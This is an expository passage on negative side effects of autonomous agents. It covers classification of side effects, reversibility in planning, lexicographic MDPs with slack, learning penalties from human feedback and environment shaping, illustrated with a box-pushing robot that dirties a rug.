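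Agents based on language models also overlook gaps in their models of the environment. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explored an environment whose rules could change. Most of the influences on the outcome that they identified were real, but they missed others. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, they described the environment the same way before and after a change. GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6% of its eligible episodes.

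In classical planning, example plans can expose a faulty model. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses language models to correct action descriptions based on plans that should work and plans that should fail. If the goal includes the rug being clean but the push action's delete list omits that fact, marking the two-push plan as one that should fail would expose the error, though someone would first have to notice the dirty rug.

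## Classifying side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability and observability

When someone notices a side effect that the agent's model leaves out, the right response depends on the type of side effect. A household may tolerate a slightly dirty rug, but a self-driving car that can't recognise a construction worker's hand signals must be taken off the road. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues classifies side effects by seven properties that help designers choose a remedy. The examples below come from the survey, and the last column applies each property to the robot that pushes its box over the rug.

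| Property | Values | Example | The dirty rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes pedestrians, which matters but hardly justifies withdrawing the car | Mild or moderate, depending on the owner |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Repainting removes a mark from a wall, but nothing restores a broken vase | Reversible, but only by someone who can wash rugs |
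| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles | Avoidable, by going through P and Q |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Pushing boxes often dirties rugs where rugs cover most of the floor | Common, since it happens on every delivery by the short route |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips scratches the wall in 20% of slips | Deterministic |
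| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot detects the scratch it has made | The robot detects the rug but not the dirt |
| Exclusivity | Stops the task or doesn't | Seagulls stop a car that must not hit obstacles | Doesn't stop the task |

Most entries in the last column depend on the robot, the room or the owner as much as on the dirt. If rugs covered every route, the dirt would be unavoidable. A robot with a washing action could reverse it, and one with a better camera could observe it. A designer therefore can't give dirty rugs a single classification that holds in every setting.

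Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are moderately severe, bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to suspend the service. In those cases, the agent has to adapt while in use.

### When a side effect is avoidable

In their later article, Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect avoidable in an environment E if some policy π completes the agent's task and

N(ζ, E) = 0 for every trajectory ζ that π can produce

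where N is the probability of the side effect. In the box problem, the policy that goes through P and Q meets this condition.

The definition puts no limit on cost. If the way round took ten times as long, the dirt would still be avoidable, though the owner might prefer a dirty rug to the wait. (An algorithm for estimating slack, described in the next section, computes the smallest cost of avoiding a side effect and returns infinity if the side effect is unavoidable.)

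The definition also counts a side effect as avoidable only if the agent can reduce its probability to exactly zero. If every route runs beside the street, the robot's sliding off the sidewalk into the street is unavoidable, even though driving slowly makes it much less likely. An agent may therefore still be able to do a lot about a side effect classified as unavoidable.

Whether a suitable policy exists depends on which actions are available to the agent. The survey's claim that puddles on every road make the side effect unavoidable is true of a car with only one speed. In the driving problem, the car can also go slowly, which splashes nobody, so a policy with N = 0 exists even if every road is wet. Whether a suitable policy exists also depends on the surroundings, which people can change, for example by rolling up the rug.

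### Undoing an action and undoing a side effect

In the survey, a side effect is reversible if the agent or someone else can undo it. Planning researchers have defined reversibility more exactly, but for actions rather than side effects. They wanted agents to recover from mistakes and avoid dead ends, which are states from which the goal is unreachable.

Eiter, Erdem and Faber's *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* calls A′ a reverse action for A if, whenever A leads from a state S to a state S′, the agent can carry out A′ in S′ and doing so always leads back to S. In the paper's example, an agent throws a block, which may land anywhere. Carrying the block back to its original place reverses the throw wherever the block landed.

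Often no single action is enough. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, proposed a broader notion that allows a sequence of actions. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, write a[s] for the state after action a in state s. The action is reversible in a set of states if, for every state s in the set where the agent can take it, there is a sequence π such that

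π[a[s]] = s

If the same sequence works for all these states, the action is uniformly reversible. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives the example of a truck that drives down a one-way road from A to B. The truck can undo the move if other roads lead from B through C back to A, but not otherwise.

Suppose the box robot could also push boxes back and wash rugs. If the rug was clean before the push from L1, the robot can undo the push by returning the box and washing the rug. If the rug was already dirty, washing would leave it cleaner than before, so the robot should only return the box. The robot therefore has to know whether the rug was clean before the push. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) point out in *Undoing the effects of action sequences* that undoing differs from ordinary planning in that the agent generally doesn't know which state it has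 to return to.

Daum, Torralba and colleagues offer a weaker test in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*. An action is rectifiable if the agent can reach a state that contains every fact that was true before, and possibly more. Returning the box and washing the rug passes this test whether or not the rug was clean before. The extra facts are harmless as long as no goal or precondition requires a fact to be false. For side effects, however, the result depends on how the designer words the facts. If the model has a fluent rug-dirty instead of rug-clean, the dirt is an extra fact, and the robot can pass the test without washing the rug.

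Neither test is quite right for side effects, because undoing the push also undoes the delivery. What the owner wants is a clean rug with the box still at L2. If s is the final state of the plan and G is the goal, the loss of the clean rug is reversible if some sequence π satisfies

G ∪ {rug-clean} ⊆ π[s]

If π may contain only the robot's actions, this tests whether the robot can reverse the damage itself. If π may also contain the owner's actions, it tests whether the damage is reversible with help. The dirty rug is reversible only with help, and a broken vase is irreversible either way. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat the side effects in their experiments as irreversible by the agent, although a person could wash the rug.

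Reversibility can also depend on chance. Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, call an action weakly reversible if the agent can undo it with luck, and strongly reversible if the agent is certain to succeed eventually. In their example, an agent airs a room by opening a closed door and window. Closing the window may break it, so the airing is only weakly reversible. If the window can break only in a draught, the agent can shut the door first and then close the window safely, which makes the airing strongly reversible. An agent that undoes its changes in the wrong order may therefore make a temporary side effect permanent.

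Limiting an agent to reversible actions would take a lot of computation. Chrpa and colleagues note that deciding whether an action is reversible is usually as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. But one proof can cover many cases. For example, a proof that unloading undoes loading can apply to any truck and any package. Daum and colleagues mention a spacecraft planner that could use irreversible actions, but only to repair failures.

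The accuracy of all these tests depends on the model. Eiter and colleagues describe a domain in which an agent can put a puppy into water and dry it with a towel, but no action takes the puppy out again. Putting it in is therefore irreversible in the model, though anyone could lift the puppy out. The opposite mistake, treating an irreversible effect as reversible, is more dangerous. A model that leaves out a household's cat would treat opening the door as reversible because the door can be closed again, even if the cat has escaped.

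### Observing a change and recognising it as unwanted

Observability describes which of three things an agent can detect: the conditions that trigger the side effect, the change itself, and the fact that somebody minds. The box robot detects only the trigger, which is the rug. According to the survey, that can be enough if a person gives feedback, because the robot can connect the person's disapproval with pushing the box on a rug. A robot that has to discover side effects by itself needs to detect the dirt and have enough general knowledge to work out that people don't want dirty rugs.

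### Choosing a method

The survey compares ten lines of work by the side effects they can handle. Three of them show how the properties narrow the choice of method. In the 2018 and 2020 methods of Zhang and colleagues, the robot treats features of the world as locked until the user frees them. In a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent learns a penalty from feedback and reduces side effects as much as it can without exceeding a limit on the loss to its task. "Any" means that the method works for every value of the property.

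| Property | Locked features, 2018 | Locked features, 2020 | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Any | Any | Not safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| Avoidability | Avoidable | Any | Any |
| Frequency | Any | Any | Frequent |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Observability | Observable | Observable | Any |
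| Exclusivity | Doesn't stop the task | Any | Doesn't stop the task |

For the dirty rug, observability determines which method can be used. The robot's state doesn't include the rug's condition, so that condition can't be locked, and only the learned penalty remains. The penalty also fits the other six properties, provided that "irreversible" means irreversible by the robot.

If the robot could observe the dirt, the choice between locking features and learning a penalty would depend on what it should do when every route crosses a rug. The robot that locks features stops if its owner permits no route, while the robot with a learned penalty delivers the box anyway and does as little damage as it can. Stopping is better when the damage would be worse than leaving the task undone, as when a program could free disk space only by deleting the sole copy of a file. A car that has to drive through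 puddles should instead limit the damage, since it would be of little use if it refused to drive in wet weather.

However, stopping can itself do harm. The cars in Boston caused trouble by stopping for seagulls. Reducing the damage is also the wrong approach for safety-critical side effects, because the agent puts its task ahead of avoiding them. For these, the survey discusses redesigning the reward function and testing the system thoroughly before anyone uses it again.

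In the full comparison, published in 2021, eight of the ten methods assume that side effects are deterministic, and the other two require the agent to observe them. None of the ten is therefore suited to a robot that occasionally slips and leaves scratches it can't see.

### A repository of real incidents

Researchers had tested most of these methods on toy problems, so Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public collection of real cases. According to Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, the collection is meant to show which assumptions are valid and help researchers move beyond simple grid worlds. People can submit cases from their own experience, published papers or the media, and the university reviews them before adding them.

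Oregon State University lists seven incidents from 2015 to 2020. Three involve Roomba vacuum cleaners, which smeared dog feces around houses, caught a sleeping woman's hair and chipped paint off doors. Two involve cars, some of which stopped for seagulls while others swerved left and right to work out where they were in their lane. In the other two, an update to Facebook's moderation software blocked small businesses' advertisements, and in 2017 Amazon's Alexa heard a request for a dollhouse on television and ordered dollhouses for people who were watching. Alexa's software presumably had a record of these orders, so it could observe them but had difficulty recognising that they were unwanted.

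The collection has only seven cases, too few to show how common each kind of side effect is. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 750 incidents from a much broader database of harm involving AI. Saisubramanian contributed six of the seven cases and Kamar the other, so the open invitation has added no cases from outside the team. The entries have a field for only one of the seven properties, whether the side effect stopped the task. The side effect stopped the task in two cases and did not in four, and the Facebook entry omits the field.

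### What users are willing to accept

The severity of a side effect depends partly on what people will tolerate. In *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian describes a study of this tolerance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers recruited 500 people for a preliminary questionnaire and invited 300 of them to complete two surveys. Each survey produced 183 valid responses.

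One survey was about a Roomba that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other was about a self-driving car that jolts its passengers by driving fast through potholes and braking hard at stop signs. Users' tolerance varied with the severity of the effect. They were willing to accept mild to moderate effects but wanted the system to minimize them.

Users were also willing to help by giving feedback, marking areas where the system could operate safely, or rearranging its surroundings. Most forms of help take some effort, and Saisubramanian describes feedback as the simplest. Users were generally also willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route. They were more positive about this for the car, which Saisubramanian attributes to human drivers also taking detours to avoid bumpy roads.

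These answers favour methods that reduce mild side effects over methods that stop the system. But the answers come from questionnaires, and people may be less patient with a machine that wets their own wall every day. The car's side effects also reached only the people inside it, and a passenger's willingness to accept a bumpy ride is weak evidence that a pedestrian would accept being splashed.

### Victims, causes and slow damage

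None of the seven properties is about who suffers the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the penalty depend on the user's tolerance, which is reasonable when the damage is to the user's own rug. In the puddle example, this lets a passenger in a hurry decide how much splashing is acceptable. A bumpy ride and a splashed pedestrian could have the same values on all seven properties, but the case for letting the passenger decide is stronger for the bumpy ride.

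The properties also don't cover the causes of side effects. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethical incidents by what caused them, who was responsible, who disclosed them and what impact they had. It argues that classifications without such factors don't help to prevent incidents. In the rug example, a designer would still need to find out whether the model or the objective caused the side effect.

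The classification also omits delayed harm. The survey acknowledges that recommender and decision-support systems may have delayed effects on people's health, their thinking or the climate. Feedback given immediately after each action would miss these effects, as would a reversibility test at the end of the plan.

Damage can also build up over many runs of the same task. A Roomba that chips a little paint off a door causes a mild side effect each time it cleans, but a hundred chips may ruin the door. Frequency measures how often the chipping happens, not how the damage accumulates. A designer who classifies each cleaning cycle separately would therefore rate every side effect as mild, even if together they ruin the door.

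## Putting the task first and side effects second, within a slack

An agent that knows which of its actions do damage still has to decide how much task performance to give up to avoid that damage. The box robot's owner might accept one extra push to keep the rug clean, but not a hundred. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) let the user set the slack, which is the largest loss on the task they will accept to reduce side effects. The agent then looks for the policy within the slack that does the least damage.

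### Lexicographic MDPs

Under a lexicographic ordering of objectives, the agent optimises the first objective and uses the second only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. This is too rigid for side effects, because the robot would ruin a rug to finish its task a fraction of a second sooner.

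*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced the lexicographic MDP (LMDP), which relaxes the ordering by allowing some slack on each objective except the last and by letting the order of the objectives depend on the state. In the paper's example, a car can drive itself on main roads but not on side streets. While the driver is alert, the car minimises travel time first, but it may take up to 10 seconds longer to use roads where it can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, its first priority is to spare them from driving.

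An LMDP has one transition function but several reward functions. The box robot needs two, one for time and one for side effects. Stated in terms of costs instead of rewards, the planning algorithm of Wray and colleagues works as follows:

1. For every state s and action a, compute Q₁(s, a), the expected discounted cost to the task if the agent takes a in s and then does whatever is best for the task.
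2. In each state, keep only the actions that satisfy Q₁(s, a) − min Q₁(s, a′) ≤ η, where the minimum is over all actions a′ available in s.
3. Using only these actions, find the policy with the lowest expected penalty for side effects.

The number η is the slack for a single action, and the user specifies the slack δ for the whole task. Wray and colleagues connect the two by considering the worst case, in which the agent loses the full η at every step. With discount factor γ, the total loss is then

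η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

Setting η = (1 − γ)δ therefore guarantees that the total loss never exceeds δ.

The extra objective can add little planning time. On road maps of ten American cities, planning with two ordered objectives took 8% longer than planning with a weighted sum for Boston, but more than four times as long for Austin.

### A budget or an exchange rate

The usual alternative is to add the objectives together, for example by counting each dirty patch of rug as three extra steps. Wray and colleagues object that good weights are hard to choose. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that time and cleaning costs come in different units, and that a weighted sum may not guarantee how well the agent does its task. They also want to keep the two reward functions separate so that a mistake in the learned penalty can't corrupt the model of the task.

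Wray and colleagues prove that an LMDP can have an optimal policy that no weighted sum of the objectives would produce. But their proof uses a problem where the order of the objectives differs between states, and Saisubramanian and colleagues use the same order in every state. With a fixed order, there is always some weight for which the best policy within the slack is also optimal for the weighted sum, although other policies may tie with it. That weight is hard to find, and it can change when the environment does, for example when furniture is moved.

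*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which representing an agent's preferences in an MDP requires two reward functions in lexicographic order rather than one. This supports strict priority more than slack, because a user who allows slack is willing to give up some task performance for less damage, which strict priority rules out.

A weight sets how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid each dirty patch, while a slack limits the total number of extra steps. At three steps per patch, avoiding ten patches justifies a detour of 30 steps. With a slack of four steps, the robot never takes more than four extra steps, however much damage it does. A slack suits an owner who cares mainly about getting the box on time, but it can also lead the robot to take all four extra steps to keep a single speck off the rug.

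### Learning the penalty

Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent learn the penalty for side effects in three steps:

1. The agent collects feedback on particular actions in particular states.
2. A program learns to predict the penalty for situations the feedback did not cover. It uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
3. The agent adds the predicted penalty to its model as a second reward function and plans again within the slack.

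The feedback can take several forms:

| Feedback | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person states the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People rarely know exact penalties |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every randomly chosen action that does damage | Mild and severe damage look the same |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions that do severe damage | The agent never learns about mild damage |
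| Corrections | A person watches the agent, stops it before a bad action and names a better one | Someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | The agent compares a person's way of doing the task with its own | The agent learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |
| Exploration | The agent tries actions in a simulator that returns penalties | Someone has to build the penalties into the simulator |

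Only random queries and exploration provide exact penalties. For the other forms, the agent assigns a penalty of zero to acceptable actions and a fixed penalty to all others. In the experiments, the fixed penalty was 10, the same as for severe damage.

Corrections and demonstrations also lead the agent to label harmless actions as harmful. After a correction, it labels every other action in that state as harmful. When a demonstration differs from its own policy, it labels its own action as harmful. If a person walks round the left side of a table and the robot would have gone round the right, the robot labels going right as harmful, even if both routes are harmless.

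### Estimating the slack

Too little slack leaves the agent no room to avoid damage, and too much may let it neglect its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids side effects completely:

1. Solve the original problem and record the expected cost V of the task.
2. Disable every action in each state where it causes a side effect, and solve the problem again. Call the new cost V̂.
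3. Return δ = |V − V̂|, or infinity if the second problem has no solution.

Slowing down for the three puddles on the car's route raises the cost from 12 to 15, so the slack is 3 without discounting. If rugs cover the whole floor, the box robot cannot deliver the box once the harmful pushes are disabled, so the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to choose the slack. The user can also override a finite slack they consider too large.

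The algorithm depends on the robot's knowledge of which actions do damage. If the robot has learned about only one of two rugs, the algorithm may return a slack that lets the robot avoid the first rug by crossing the second.

The method also aims to remove all damage, even when the last improvement is worth little. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that avoids side effects completely with a slack of 50% of the task's value, but incurs an expected penalty of only 3 with a slack of 25%. Many users would prefer the smaller slack. The researchers suggest showing the user the results for several slacks instead of one.

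Because the slack is measured from the best possible performance, adding a faster option can make the agent cause a side effect it previously avoided. Suppose the robot can cross the rug in ten steps or go round it in 14, and its owner allows four extra steps. The robot goes round. Then somebody opens a door, creating an eight-step route that also crosses the rug. The limit falls from 14 steps to 12, so the robot now dirties the rug, even though the clean route still takes 14 steps. A fixed limit of 14 steps would avoid this, but if the shortest route ever took 15 steps, no policy would satisfy it.

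### A detour that the local rule forbids

The slack algorithm computes a loss for the whole task, whereas the planning algorithm divides the slack among single actions. The two can conflict. Take the same ten-step and 14-step routes, with a cost of 1 per step, and suppose that they separate at a fork where the robot starts and don't meet again until the goal. With γ = 0.95, the route over the rug has a discounted cost of

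1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁹ = (1 − 0.95¹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 8.03

The same calculation for 14 steps gives about 10.25. The slack algorithm returns the difference, δ ≈ 2.22, which is exactly enough for the clean route. But the planning algorithm uses η = 0.05 × 2.22 ≈ 0.11.

| | Over the rug | Round the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 14 |
| Discounted cost | 8.03 | 10.25 |
| Extra cost of choosing this route at the fork | 0 | 2.22 |
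| Within δ = 2.22 for the whole task | Yes | Yes |
| Within η = 0.11 for one action | Yes | No |

The robot therefore crosses the rug, even though its owner has allowed enough slack for the detour. The formula for η leaves room for a loss at every later step, but the detour's whole loss comes from one decision. A precaution with a loss of 0.1 at every step would be allowed.

For the rule to permit the detour, δ would have to be about 44. Never delivering the box has a discounted cost of only 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so the owner would have to grant more slack than the robot could use. As γ approaches 1, η approaches zero and the rule permits almost no sacrifice.

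Wray and colleagues describe their formula as a worst-case guarantee that one can relax in practice, so a designer might set η to 2.22 directly. The robot may now take the detour, but it may also waste any amount of time. A step in the wrong direction loses less than 2, counting the step back, so the rule allows it in every state and any number of times. If every route crossed a rug, the policy with the lowest penalty would be to wander forever without delivering the box.

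Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein criticised the local rule later in 2015. They concluded that it can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one within the slack, according to *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022). For example, the robot at the fork compares only the cost to the task, so it would cross the rug even if the penalty for dirtying the rug were a million. Srivastava and colleagues ran into the same problem when dividing the slack among states left too little for wrapping the box.

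### One limit for the whole policy

Pineda and colleagues proposed solving a series of constrained MDPs instead. A constrained MDP minimises one cost while keeping others below fixed limits. The agent first finds V, the lowest possible cost of the task, and then solves

minimise the expected penalty for side effects, subject to: expected cost of the task from the start ≤ V + δ

At the fork, the limit is 8.03 + 2.22 = 10.25, so the robot goes round the rug. A further objective would add another problem to the series, and that problem would also limit the penalty. Each problem is a linear program like those Zhang and colleagues use for locked features.

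An optimal policy of this kind may have to choose at random. If the owner halves the slack to 1.11, the robot can go round the rug with probability at most one half. At one half, its expected cost is 9.14, exactly the limit, and it dirties the rug on half its deliveries. Without randomisation, it would have to cross the rug every time. Finding the best policy that doesn't randomise is NP-hard.

The owner may not want a robot that decides by coin toss, because the limit applies to the average and the robot may exceed it on any one delivery. Miura and colleagues note that a deterministic policy can still be useful when people need to understand it.

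Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches on three kinds of problem: a racetrack, a search for survivors, and a hybrid car that chooses its route and when to run its engine. These problems have no discounting, so the original formula would make η zero, and they tried various values instead. In the rescue problem, the local rule produced sudden jumps in time and fuel as η changed, while the constrained method traded one against the other smoothly. On one racetrack, the local rule gave up no time for the other objectives, but it did about as well on them as the constrained method. The local rule can do very badly in theory, but its losses in these tests were modest.

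The constrained method needs more computation because the basic linear program covers every state. Miura and colleagues reduced the computation with a heuristic search that adds states only as promising policies reach them. On a racetrack with 74,636 states, the basic program took between 362 and 884 seconds, depending on the slack, while their fastest search at each slack took between 18 and 26 seconds. On 30 rescue problems with roughly 88 million states each, the basic program solved none within an hour and two gigabytes of memory, while the best version of the search solved 28.

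*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes further shortcomings of existing methods for ordered objectives in agents that learn by trial and error. It proposes fixes and a new algorithm that optimises the policy directly.

### How the forms of feedback compare

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their method on five 15-by-15 grids for box pushing and five for driving, with a penalty of 10 for severe damage and 5 for mild. Splashing a puddle was severe if pedestrians were nearby and mild otherwise. They computed the slack with their algorithm, using γ = 0.95, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

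Corrections needed the fewest samples, since each one gives the agent an acceptable action in a state it visits. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the damage with 500 samples. Lenient approval did less well because the agent never learned about mild damage. Demonstrations were the least reliable. They were better than no feedback, but more of them didn't always reduce the damage. Sometimes the person demonstrated a route that exceeded the slack, so the agent couldn't follow it.

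Exploration worked well whether the agent tried a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The agent mostly stayed near its original route, which was usually where it needed information about damage. A weighted-sum baseline adapted from relative reachability, a method from alignment research, did poorly with penalties learned from random queries. But with a perfect model of the damage, it sometimes came close to the best possible result.

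Because the feedback was simulated, these comparisons are better evidence about the information in each kind of feedback than about the people who would give it. At ten seconds each, 500 approvals would take a person nearly an hour and a half, which is a lot to ask for one room. The box robot's penalty also depended on only two features, so a few examples could cover every rug of the same kind.

### What the slack bought

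On problems with avoidable side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the value their algorithm returned. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, but the cost of the task changed little. The estimated slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task.

These results are hard to reconcile with the article's formula for η. In the driving problem, a slow move costs 1 more than a fast one. With γ = 0.95, the local rule would let the car slow down only if δ were at least 20, far more than 15% of the cost of crossing such a grid. If the software had followed the formula, extra slack could hardly have helped the car avoid a splash. The software presumably used a looser rule, so the guarantee that the loss stays within δ may not apply to these experiments.

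To test unavoidable side effects, the researchers arranged the rugs so that the box robot couldn't reach its goal without doing some damage. They left out driving, where the side effects are always avoidable. The algorithm returned infinity for the slack, so they set it to 15% of the task's expected cost. Most forms of feedback compared with one another about as they had before, but demonstrations now did about as well as the rest.

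Strict approval did worse than before because the robot now had to choose between kinds of damage. Suppose one route crosses two severe patches and another crosses three mild ones, with true penalties of 20 and 15, ignoring discounting. After strict approval, the robot assigns 10 to every patch, so it calculates penalties of 20 and 30 and picks the more damaging route. After lenient approval, it assigns 0 to mild patches, so it calculates 20 and 0 and chooses correctly. But it would then have no reason to avoid mild patches when it could cross bare floor instead, so neither kind of approval is better in every room.

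### Choosing which feedback to ask for

Since each form of feedback has its own weakness, an agent could combine them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that chooses which states to ask about and which form of feedback to request. It groups its states into clusters, gives more weight to clusters where it has found more side effects, and samples states according to these weights. It then picks the form of feedback from which it expects to learn the most about those states, taking into account how much effort each form requires from the person and how likely the person is to respond. After each round, it updates the weights and samples again.

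For the box robot, this could mean asking for approval on one kind of surface and a demonstration on another. Focusing on places where it has already found problems makes sense when damage clusters, as it does on rugs, but the robot may be slow to find problems elsewhere.

### Harm that should come before the task

If avoiding damage would worsen task performance by more than the slack allows, the agent causes the damage, so the method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues expect that an agent facing such harm would have to prioritize avoiding it over the task.

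If the order were reversed, a car that minimised risk first, with no slack, would stay in the garage, because every journey carries some risk of an accident. Wray and colleagues make a similar point that a strict order would rule out even a large saving if it added a tiny risk. Safety therefore needs some slack too, and somebody has to decide how much risk that slack allows.

A designer could also rank avoiding serious harm above the task and avoiding mild damage below it. Weld and Etzioni use a similar ranking, with dont-disturb constraints above the goal and restore constraints below it. An LMDP can represent such a ranking because it allows any number of objectives, but it would need separate penalties for serious and mild harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead add both into one total, in which two splashed puddles count as much as one splashed pedestrian.

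The way the agent learns is also unsuitable when side effects could cause serious harm. Someone may have to see an injury before the agent gets feedback about it, and exploration is safe only in a simulator that already includes the danger. Even if safety were ranked first, an agent that hadn't yet learned about a danger would assign it no penalty.

The right order may also change during a task. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) studies agents that meet several contexts, each with its own order of objectives and possibly its own reward functions. A car might put safety strictly first near a school and allow some slack on an empty road. If it mistook the school for an office building, it would apply the wrong order.

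## Changing the environment to prevent side effects

If a robot keeps pushing its box over the rug, its owner can roll up the rug. This is environment shaping, which means changing an agent's surroundings, rather than the agent, so that its actions do less harm. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed it as a remedy for side effects in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), and Saisubramanian and colleagues developed it further in their 2022 article.

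Shaping the environment can help where learning from feedback fails. A robot can't learn to avoid rugs if it can't tell them from the floor, and even if it can, there may be rugs on every route. Rolling up the rugs solves both problems without changing the robot's software.

Companies already adapt buildings to robots. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite Amazon, which improved its warehouse layout, covered skylights to reduce glare, and repositioned air conditioning units to blow sideways. Amazon made these changes to help its robots do their work, whereas shaping an environment to prevent side effects protects the surroundings from the robot.

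### Earlier work on changing the environment

The idea that an agent can change its environment for its own benefit is older than research on side effects. *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990) examined how an agent could impose order on its surroundings to make its planning and learning more effective. *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (Hammond and Converse, 1991) argued that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as discover them. For example, a robot that always returns its tools to the same shelf never has to plan a search for them. *The stabilization of environments* (Hammond, Converse and Grass, 1995) returned to the subject.

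In goal recognition design, someone other than the agent changes the environment to help an observer. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) describes an airport where passengers walk from one entrance to either the domestic or the international gates. A passenger on a shortest path can take four steps before having to turn left or right, so security staff may have to wait four steps to learn where the passenger is going. Keren and colleagues call this number the worst-case distinctiveness. In their example, one barrier reduces it from four to zero.

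Goal recognition design requires that the shortest route to each gate stay as short as before. Among the designs that reveal the goal earliest, it selects the one that changes the least. Environment shaping also limits how much the agent's task may suffer, and takes the cost of each change into account. *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (2017), which Keren wrote with Zilberstein and others, applied design to environments where actions have uncertain outcomes, to improve the agent's performance.

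### The actor and the designer

Saisubramanian and colleagues divide the work between an actor and a designer. The actor is the robot, which plans for its task and has no information about side effects. The designer is usually the robot's user, though it could be another program. Neither has the other's model, but they share a configuration file, such as a map of the room. The actor also gives the designer sample trajectories from its current policy rather than the whole policy, because a large policy is hard to represent compactly.

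The designer has a finite list Ω of possible modifications. Each is a sequence of steps, such as moving a table and then removing a rug, and the list includes making no change. No modification may alter the actor's start or goal. The designer also has a model of the penalty for side effects. For a policy π in environment E, the utility of a modification ω is

U(ω) = R(π, E) − R(π, E after ω) − C(E, ω)

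where R is the penalty for side effects and C is the cost of the modification. The designer therefore picks the modification with the greatest reduction in penalty minus cost. The formula assumes that the actor will keep its present policy, which may be wrong. It also puts damage and effort in the same unit, so somebody has to decide how much work a clean rug is worth.

Two limits apply. The actor has a slack δ_A on its task, measured from its best performance in the original environment. The designer's tolerance δ_D is the penalty that the designer is willing to leave in place. The algorithm works as follows:

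1. The actor plans in the original environment and shares sample trajectories.
2. The designer reconstructs the policy from the trajectories and estimates its penalty. If this is the lowest penalty so far, the designer records the current environment as the best one.
3. If the penalty is within δ_D, the algorithm stops.
4. Otherwise, the designer picks the modification with the highest utility. If that is "no change", the algorithm stops.
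5. The designer applies the modification to the original environment on a trial basis and removes it from the list. The actor plans again.
6. If the actor can't complete its task within δ_A, it returns no trajectories, and the designer undoes the modification and goes back to step 4. Otherwise, the actor shares new trajectories and the algorithm continues from step 2.

The algorithm also stops when the designer has tried every modification. In all cases it returns the best environment recorded.

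Each trial starts from the original room, so the algorithm never combines two modifications by itself. If the robot dirties a rug and knocks over a vase, someone has to list "cover the rug and move the vase" as a single modification.

A long list of modifications requires a lot of replanning, so the designer may set a budget of b modifications to consider. The program compares them in pairs, and if two lead to similar environments, it drops the more expensive one, until b are left. The experiments used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of facts that two descriptions share divided by the total number of distinct facts in the two. Suppose each description has 20 facts and two differ only in which corner the vase is in. They share 19 of 21 distinct facts, so their distance is about 0.1 and the program may drop one. This saves time when either corner would do. But moving the vase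 one cell left or one cell right also produces two environments that are just as similar, and perhaps only one of those moves takes it out of the robot's path.

### One round with the rug

In the box-pushing experiments, dirtying the rug carries a penalty of 5. Removing the rug costs 0.4 per unit of area, while covering it with a protective sheet or blocking access to it costs 0.2 per unit. Suppose the rug covers six cells, a barrier along three cells closes it off, and each delivery over the rug incurs the penalty once. The robot takes two pushes over the rug or three around it, every push succeeds, and both δ_A and δ_D are zero.

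| Modification | Cost | Penalty if the policy stays the same | Utility | What the robot does after replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 0.6 | 0 | 4.4 | Needs three pushes, which exceeds its slack |
| Protective sheet | 1.2 | 0 | 3.8 | Makes the same two pushes |
| Removal | 2.4 | 0 | 2.6 | Makes the same two pushes |
| No change | 0 | 5 | 0 | Makes the same two pushes |

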